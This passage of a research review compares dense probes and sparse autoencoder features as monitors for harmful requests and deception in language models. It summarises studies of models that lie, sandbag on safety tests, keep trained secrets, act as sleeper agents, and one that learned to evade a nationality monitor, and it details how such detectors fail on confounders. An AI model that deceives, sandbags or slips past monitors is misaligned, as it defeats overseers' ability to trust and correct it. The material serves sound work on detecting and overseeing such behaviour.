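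The second experiment tested that more directly. A language model replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something benign but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma-3-4B wrongly flagged 76% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmful, and 92% of those from another collection. When the language model rephrased the cleaned prompts to remove their characteristic structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, depending on the model probed and the collection.

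Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, the typical ways of phrasing a harmful request. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the cleaning instructions called for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words. One example changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A model might treat such a phrase as a misspelled harmful request, and rephrasing could remove the odd words along with the structure. The probes clearly raised false alarms about prompts that resembled their harmful training examples, but it is less clear how much of that resemblance was grammatical.

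Vocabulary affected the probes' results in the third experiment. The probes had false positive rates between 40% and 80% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Yet the models could recognise harm when asked. Three of them correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of the same collections. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the probes failed to use knowledge the models had. Alternatively, a model may make such a judgement mainly when asked, and the activation at the end of an ordinary prompt may contain only part of the information needed to make it.

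### Accounting for the difference

The two experiments differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

| | DeepMind | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench, some with jailbreaks | One collection, up to 500 prompts |
| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca, plus innocuous tasks containing harmful text | Up to 500 Alpaca prompts |
| Formatting | Known differences removed | No comparable clean-up reported |
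| Layer | 20 | Last, with checks on the first and middle |
| Tokens | Usually the maximum over the prompt | Last token |
| Measure | AUROC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |

The choice of layer probably explains little. Wang and colleagues repeated one test with three models at three layers, and accuracy on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46%. Pooling (combining scores from several tokens) doesn't look decisive either. The DeepMind team generally got the best results by taking the maximum score over the prompt, but using a single token at the end of the user's turn worked about as well.

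Hard negatives are a more convincing explanation. The training data for DeepMind's probe labelled harmful text as harmless when the user only wanted a word count, so the probe could not succeed by detecting dangerous words. The probes in Wang and colleagues' experiments had no such examples in their training data, where alarming vocabulary reliably predicted the harmful label. They then flagged the question about the Python process.

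The format of the prompts probably contributed too. In DeepMind's early data, questions appeared only among the harmless prompts. Judging by its name, ForbiddenQuestions would tend to link questions with harm, and a probe that learned this link would miss harmful instructions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains questions and the probes flagged only 5% to 21% of it.

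The difference between the two measures also exaggerates the contrast. Suppose every new harmful prompt scores 0.4 and every new harmless one scores 0.1. The AUROC is 1, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the harmful prompts. Some of the probes that failed at their original threshold may therefore have ranked the new prompts reasonably well, though not all of them ranked the prompts perfectly. The Gemma-3-27B probe in the first row of the results flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench. The flagged prompts therefore outscored every harmful one, so the AUROC for those two collections can't have been above 0.898.

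The result of a larger study, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), falls between these two. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails that a model processes). Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained a dense probe on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overall AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. On three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

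At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 43% of HarmBench when HarmBench was left out. This suggests that the direction of transfer matters. DeepMind trained on HarmBench and tested on AdvBench, which may be easier than the reverse. The HarmBench result also shows that varied training data doesn't fully solve the transfer problem. Results depended heavily on which token the probe read. Using the final token before the model's reply raised detection on HarmBench to 65%, but lowered it on another dataset from 71% to 29%.

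None of this fully explains DeepMind's near-perfect score, which may also reflect a remaining confounder. DeepMind describes adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts, and adding text-processing tasks to harmful text to make it innocuous. If harmless requests never came with a jailbreak, a probe could have relied partly on the difference between role-play and text processing, which would also have held for the new jailbreaks and tasks in the OOD set. The published results give one AUROC for the whole set, so they don't show whether the probe did equally well on plain AdvBench requests and on prompts that merely look toxic.

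Neither team has reported changing these choices one at a time. An informative test would be to retrain DeepMind's probe without the innocuous tasks and run both versions on the cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues. If these hard negatives made the difference, the original probe should raise far fewer false alarms than the retrained one.

### Other concepts

Dense and sparse probes may rank differently on concepts other than harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to deciding whether one statement follows from another. They asked whether an engineer who already had several standard methods would gain anything by adding sparse probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, so that a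 lucky test score couldn't affect the choice.

Sparse probes did not help on average. The researchers had expected them to do better when training data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, but found no consistent gain in any of these conditions. One early success also depended on a weak baseline. Sparse probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the tasks, and those that could use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt did so on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could learn which tokens to weight.

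Dense probes also did better on average in eight tests where the data changed, for example into another language. In one test, a single feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English prompts but 0.64 in French ones. The feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its name, "mentions of living rooms", gave no reason to expect this.

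*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma models. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, plus a test set with hard negatives that used related words in a different sense. The table gives the average AUROC of selected methods.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
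| Best dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its name | 0.695 |

The order changed little when only about 1% of the examples contained the concept. Most of the sparse autoencoder's disadvantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature instead of relying on its name. They acknowledge that poor names account for part of the low score. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts another finding from the same benchmark by choosing and naming features with supervision, but the rebuttal concerns changing a model's output rather than detecting concepts.

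The ranking was less clear in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which studied answerability, meaning whether a model has enough information to answer a question. The training data paired passages with questions. On new examples of the same kind, a dense probe was about 90% accurate and the best single features about 80%. On other data, both were inconsistent. At layer 31 of a Gemma 2 model, the probe and several features worked well on equations with missing variables, but on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, the probe did badly and a few features did considerably better.

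For some of these other datasets, the dictionary also contained good features that the original search had missed because other features classified the training passages better. An engineer would have needed examples from the new datasets to find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on familiar data but didn't beat the best single feature on other data.

### Cases where sparse methods won

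Results from 2026 show that the better method depends on the model and task. Fomin compared dense probes with probes on dictionary features, again leaving out one dataset at a time. The dense probe did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838, but the dictionary features did better on Gemma-3-27B, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%.

However, the dictionary features were not immune to confounders. Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on individual datasets:

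r = the smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out) / (weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight hardly changes has an r near 1, and a negative r means its weight changes sign. If features with r below 0.5 count as shortcuts, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% with other cut-offs. A classifier using dictionary features also identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried much the same information.

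Individual neurons did well in another comparison. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) tested whether probes could tell when a model needs an external tool, such as a calculator or search engine. With 900 training prompts, a sparse probe using 151 inputs reached an AUROC of 0.934 on new prompts. A dense probe with 94,720 inputs reached 0.880, down from 0.9998 on its training prompts. The DeepMind team had hoped for this benefit from sparse probes, but here the dense probe had over 100 inputs for every training example. The paper warns that the result doesn't mean dense probes are weak in general.

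Sparse features had their largest advantage in Yeo and colleagues' study of refusal. They trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on ordinary harmful requests and on jailbroken ones that the model had complied with. The sparse probes used only the features tied to refusal. They averaged 86% accuracy against 68% for dense probes on Gemma-2-2B, and 75% against 51% on Llama-3.1-8B.

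But these scores measure whether a probe predicts the model's refusal, not whether it recognises a harmful request. A jailbroken request that the model answered was labelled harmless, so a probe that called it harmful was marked wrong. The last column below shows what the same results would mean for a monitor of harmful intent.

| Model and probe | Ordinary harmful requests flagged | Jailbroken requests: correct about refusal | Jailbroken requests: flagged as harmful |
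|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, dense | 85% | 52% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sparse | 88% | 85% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse | 83% | 66% | 34% |

For a company that wants to detect harmful customer requests, the dense probes are better at catching jailbroken ones on both models. The Llama probe caught nearly all of them after training only on ordinary requests, which fits DeepMind's result better than Wang and colleagues'. But the test set contained no harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, so the probe may have flagged any prompt in that style.

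### Whether the contests favour probes

One commenter on DeepMind's report objects that the experiment was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it started with a human concept and looked for it in the model. If the model's own concept is the "schmarmful intent" mentioned earlier, a dictionary could represent it perfectly and still lose the comparison. A discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by two of the researchers behind the 113-task study, adds that even an ideal dictionary could lose in that study if the model didn't represent the concept at the chosen layer, or represented it through more parts than the sparse probe could use.

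This objection weakens the claim that dictionaries fail to capture a model's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage in such comparisons. They also found a case in which a discovered feature seemed to match a concept better than the human labels did. Three language models checked labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about 25% of those labels. On the disputed sentences, a single feature for bad grammar agreed with the vote more often than a dense probe trained on the original labels did.

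But the use of human concepts can't explain all of the losses. The 500 concepts in the study by Wu and colleagues came from the names of the dictionary's own features, and dense probes still did better. This evidence is only partial, because each name is a human description of a feature and may be wrong. DeepMind's reconstruction result is stronger evidence. A perfect dictionary of the model's concepts would reproduce the activation exactly, so a dense probe on the reconstruction would do as well as one on the original activation.

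The commenter proposed a fairer test: predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. The refusal study comes close to this, and sparse features did much better in it than dense probes. But the dense probes could hardly learn to distinguish harm from refusal, because the two occurred together in their training examples, whereas the sparse probes used features found by testing which ones affect refusal. A dense probe trained on some jailbroken requests that the model had answered would be a better comparison.

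The reason for a loss matters less for the company's monitor, which has the practical task of enforcing a policy on harmful requests. A reply in the discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concedes that the results may mean little for people who use sparse autoencoders only for discovery. It adds that the autoencoders are much less useful for practical tasks if they capture the model's concepts "and not the things we want".

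## Deception: one label for several internal states

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Researchers use two definitions. A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and it deceives strategically if it tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Either can happen without the other, since an actor says false things without deceiving the audience, and a salesperson can mislead a customer using only true statements. An overseer who trains one probe for "deception" may therefore be looking for a single signal when the model has several.

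### A probe for strategic deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest positive result. The paper tests a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in situations where the model has a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip, against company policy, and then has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging.

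The training data were much simpler. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take a plain fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.
3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
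4. Fit a linear probe that predicts which instruction the model received.

The reply is the same in both cases, so the probe can't tell them apart by the wording. Leaving out the last few tokens also keeps it from relying on whether the finished sentence is true. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the remaining signal as reflecting the intention to deceive.

The probe's AUROC on the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found an error in how the released code sets the alarm threshold. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2% but didn't affect the AUROC.

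The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations and to errors in combining scores from many tokens. In follow-up work, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Levy had earlier tested classifiers built from similar instructions and concluded that they mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

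The recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten test sets. On sandbagging it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally, it was 0.374, which means that the probe scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones more often than not.

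### Probes matched to types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues then looked for better instructions. They had a language model write instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery, and for seven kinds of harmless behaviour, such as joking. Another 34 pairs expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. From a baseline of 0.689, the average AUROC rose to 0.721 with the single pair that did best on a small validation set, and to 0.797 with the best type-specific pair for each test set.

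The second figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each pair after seeing all the scores. To estimate how much of the gain was luck, they split each test set in half, chose the best type-specific probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. So the advantage was partly real, but it was less reliable on the test sets where every probe did badly.

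They also generated a new test set for each of the 16 types. The probe intended for a type ranked among the best three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance. It beat the original probe for 12 types. These results support matching a probe to the expected kind of deception, but they also show that a type's name doesn't reliably indicate which probe will detect it.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the training facts explained 2.5%, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect types of deceptive intent and that the subject of the lie hardly matters. However, the pairs differ in wording as well as in the type of deception they describe. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions changed greatly when only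 the framing of the prompts changed, so some of the 70.6% may reflect wording.

The probes' scores suggest that the model has fewer than 16 separate signals. The probes for six types, including white lies, evasion and forgery, had scores with an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including bluffs, concealment and overt lies, formed a looser group with an average of 0.53. The probe for counterfeiting matched none of the others.

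In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The original probe flags this answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie, whereas the probe for overt lies responds more to whether the statement is correct.

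### Many directions for one label

Researchers can also test whether deception is one thing inside a model by counting the directions that represent it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six versions of the Qwen 2.5 model argue for either the right or the wrong answer to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and were 70% to 80% accurate on those with at least 7 billion. Their accuracy exceeded 90% on a 7-billion-parameter version trained to reason.

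They then deleted the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger ones.

This has at least two possible explanations. The models may represent deception only weakly, so that each probe combines many faint clues, such as hedging, unusual vocabulary or a lack of supporting detail. Or they may represent it strongly and in several places, in which case it would also survive many deletions. Jiang found in small models that a new probe usually did as well as the deleted one, even for simple properties like bracket depth.

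A single direction can also take many rounds to remove, because a probe trained on limited data only approximates it. Suppose deceptive and honest arguments differ along just one direction, and a probe's direction has cosine similarity c with it. Deleting the probe's direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the difference. If c is 0.6 in every round, each round leaves 80%, and it takes about ten rounds to reduce the difference to a tenth of its original size. If c is 0.3, it takes 49. We therefore can't infer from the number of rounds how many kinds of deception a model distinguishes.

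The probes' failure on the smallest models is more suggestive, but it also has several possible explanations. A small model may not know which answer is correct, in which case arguing for the wrong one would not conflict with anything it believes. It may also fail to follow the instruction. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that a wrong argument written on request is true deception.

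A more informative check would be whether probes from different rounds flag the same answers, and whether each probe also works on another kind of lie. If different probes work on different kinds of lies, that would be evidence for several signals.

### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

The type of lie in the training data also matters. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture. The training examples came from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest chat replies, and the test examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B at two depths. For comparison, the last column shows a probe trained on part of the test set. This probe reads the model's activation after a follow-up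 question about whether it had deceived the user.

| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same test, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous exam question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

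In the last row, the probe has an AUROC of 0.13, meaning it scores the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of pairs. It has therefore picked up something that is stronger in the honest answers. The probe trained on the same test does separate honest answers from lies, so a signal that distinguishes them is present, although it may be a confounder specific to that test.

No single type of training lie worked best on every test. For the probe at 66% depth, training on fabrications worked best for detecting lies about being human, and training on omissions worked best for both kinds of lie about hazardous knowledge. Training on the mixture was never best. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that combining types may blur the signal. Alternatively, the mixture may have had too few examples of each type, since the experiments used 1,000 DolusChat examples in total. The researchers did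 no significance tests, so small differences between the types may be due to chance.

Switching to discovered features didn't solve the problem. On Gemma 2 27B, the average AUROC on each test differed by at most 0.04 between sparse autoencoder features and full activations.

### Characters who deny the facts

Companies often give their model a role to play, so a lie detector should work while the model is in character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character whose beliefs contradict the facts. The 15 characters were drawn equally from real life (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), fiction (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and history (such as a medieval physician). After human review, this gave 8,916 responses. An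 answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

Most of the eight earlier probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every truthful answer followed the assistant's prompt and every lie followed a character's prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore inserted both answers after the character's prompt and scored them again. This introduced two new differences between the answers, because after that prompt the truthful answer is less likely than the lie and doesn't fit the role.

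They also built three test sets in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, a wrong answer to the next question is far more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
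- **Compliance.** The model must give a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the right answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives each probe's AUROC for telling truthful answers from false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because one appears in two versions, and the new probe follows them.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
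|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
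| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies from DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
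| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On this model, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On the compliance test, which was the hardest, all but one of them usually ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful than a right answer that didn't. The exception gave reversed rankings on other tests. The score of the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when truthful answers and lies followed the same prompt.

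The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers were inserted after the assistant's prompt and 0.328 when they were inserted after a character's prompt, so inserting answers doesn't explain such drops. The earlier probes seem to depend on the truth also being the likely and obedient answer.

This may explain why Moustafa and colleagues' probes ranked lies about hazardous knowledge as truths. A model that falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous is lying, but it is also doing what its safety training encourages. A probe that scores obedience as honesty would rank that lie as truthful. Moustafa and colleagues' training examples came from DolusChat, as did those for the probe that scored 0.032 on the compliance test. The explanation is still uncertain because the two studies used different models, and a probe trained on DolusChat for Gemma 3 27B scored 0.989 on the same test.

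### Training that separates truth from obedience

The new probe learns from elementary facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some examples are true and false statements, including negated ones. In the rest, a system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For instance, the model is told always to answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest, although the models assign more than 99% of the probability to the obedient "No". The probe therefore can't succeed on these examples by detecting which answer is obedient or likely.

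In ablations, reading the activation at the token that ends the model's reply, instead of at the statement's last word, raised the AUROC on the character answers from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the orders to answer wrongly then raised the score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000.

The perfect scores on the three special tests aren't surprising, since the researchers designed the probe's training data with those confounders in mind. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because that data contains no characters. The new probe also did well on two Gemma models, averaging 0.900 or above, but some earlier probes did better in particular conditions. Its weakest result was 0.693, for a British wizard on Gemma 3 27B when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. Fictional characters were the hardest on all three models, perhaps because the models' training data describes fictional worlds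 in such detail that facts about them get mixed up with facts about ours.

On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.171 on characters when both answers followed the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that there are probably unidentified confounders, and the new probe may rely on one of them.

The new probe also detects something narrower than deception. It should catch a false claim about a fee even when the company has told its model to play an enthusiastic salesperson. It isn't designed to catch a model that conceals the fee using only true statements, and it might well flag a villain's lines in a short story. The researchers chose this target for safety reasons, since a user who reads a falsehood faces the same risk whatever the model's reason for writing it.

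### Why the labels are uncertain

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, and that this is the main obstacle to progress. Chughtai, one of Smith's co-authors, had also worked on Goldowsky-Dill's probe.

Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. An opossum misleads predators when it plays dead, but it does this by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently against an opponent who had seen the cards. Researchers have to vary what a model's target believes, and see whether the model's behaviour changes, to find out which of these it resembles.

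It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a model intended to deceive. In one experiment, developers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned this or just acquired a habit of writing that way. The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe detected almost perfectly, since a trigger may set off a conditioned response without any intention to deceive.

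In other cases, a model that appears to lie may be writing fiction. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse. When asked who would most likely write such prompts, it usually named an AI safety researcher or another AI specialist. The insider trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used raises a similar doubt, because it gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha. Their probe may have detected the model playing a deceptive character, which could differ internally from trying to deceive a real user.

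An instruction can also lead a model to give a wrong answer without trying to mislead the user. In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, the user asks a question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal", which suggests it was not trying to fool the user.

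A prompt may even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, telling a model in a MASK role to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, then saying so isn't a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

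Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to measure such changes with truth probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B adopt historical figures, such as Darwin, and used the probes to score false statements that each figure would have believed. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The table compares the scores for three kinds of training and shows the share of false claims that the model kept defending when challenged.

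| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on a character's values and self-description | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The figures in the last row come from different statements, and the 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. With prompting alone, the model adopted a character's identity every time, but its truth representation changed little. This suggests that ordinary role-play often leaves a model's beliefs largely intact, while some training changes them.

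But the two measures gave different results for the deeper character training. It made the model defend false claims slightly more often than misalignment training did, yet raised the truth score less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Using a truth probe to decide what a model believes assumes that the probe measures belief, which is part of what a lie detector would need to establish.

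We can often infer what people and animals believe from their actions because we have a good idea of what they want. An animal that keeps returning to an empty bowl probably expects food. Smith and colleagues point out that we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the goals of a language model. In ordinary conversation, a model also only produces text, so there may be no separate action to show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

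### Labels from falsehoods, written reasoning and training

One way around these problems is to look for statements the model knows are false, as the probe for anti-factual characters does, rather than for deceptive intent. Examples of such statements are much easier to produce, and many deceptive plans require the model to make one. But engineers still need to find out what the model believes and whether its training has merely taught it to repeat a phrase, and they need to decide whether fiction counts as a false statement. They would also need another method to catch plans that mislead with true statements.

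Another way to label deception is to use the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes down a plan to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But a probe trained on such labels may learn to recognise written plans and miss a model that deceives without writing one. Smith and colleagues consider the approach sound for 2025 models but expect it to become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning internally.

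A third option is to train a model to have a secret and lie about it. This raises the same difficulty, because someone has to show that the model believes the secret. A model trained to say the sky is green could still believe it is blue, have changed its mind, or be repeating a phrase without any relevant belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

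They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One learned to assume its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing and then does so. Its use of the belief in an unrelated task is good evidence that it has learned more than a stock denial.

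Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. When prompts told the original models to lie, three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the score fell to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe and to about 0.5 for the other two, a probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's recipe and a detector that used the probabilities of a model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions.

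A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which favours a detector that reads that reasoning. They describe the problem as circular, because researchers must detect a model's true belief in some other way before they can show that it is lying. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

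The results for prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detection methods tended to work better on more capable models. This is evidence against the idea that capable models are inherently harder to read, but it doesn't show that the detectors will work on lies that a model has learned through training.

How much this matters depends on what an overseer wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues think imperfect detectors could plausibly help auditors find bad behaviour, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. They think current detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95% probability".

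### Whether simple lies are enough

Despite these doubts, a detector trained on simple cases may still work on serious ones. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was trained on plain facts and still detected concealed insider trading, and the probe trained to separate truth from obedience carried over from chemical symbols to conspiracy theorists. Machine learning has many other examples of simple training that generalises surprisingly well. Smith and colleagues accept that this could happen with deception, but they object that nobody can check that it has without confirmed cases of strategic deception, and a developer would want such evidence before delaying a product because of an alarm.

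In some experiments, detectors trained on factual statements also worked on role-play, but detectors trained on prompted lies mostly failed on lies that models had been trained to tell. Even a detector that recognised every lie could miss some harmful behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes can miss a model that treats its harmful conduct as right.

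Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that both talk and act. If the company's model tells a customer that it has filed a refund request but the system log contains no request, the engineers know the statement was false. They would still need to find out whether the model represented the statement as false or had misread the result of a failed command. Cases from real use tend to have more possible explanations than constructed ones, so each may need its own investigation before the engineers can use it as a labelled example.

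## Monitoring that combines named and discovered concepts

The company wants to catch deception, so it has good reason to start from a named concept. But it doesn't know whether or how its model represents deception, so it also has reason to look at what the model has learned. Researchers have combined the two approaches by using discovered patterns to clean a probe's training data, replace the probe, check its alarms, or limit its inputs.

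### Cleaning a probe's training data

Smith and colleagues used discovered features to find confounders while preparing their experiment on harmful intent. The procedure is short:

1. Run the harmful and harmless prompts through a model that already has a sparse autoencoder.
2. For each feature, compare its average activation on the two groups.
3. Look at what the features with the largest differences respond to.
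4. If a difference has nothing to do with harm, edit the data until it no longer separates the groups.
5. Train an ordinary probe on the edited data.

A feature for question marks, for example, showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and the team also found other differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues presume that a dense probe trained on the original data would have learned these differences and done worse on new kinds of prompt. If so, the sparse autoencoders contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed them.

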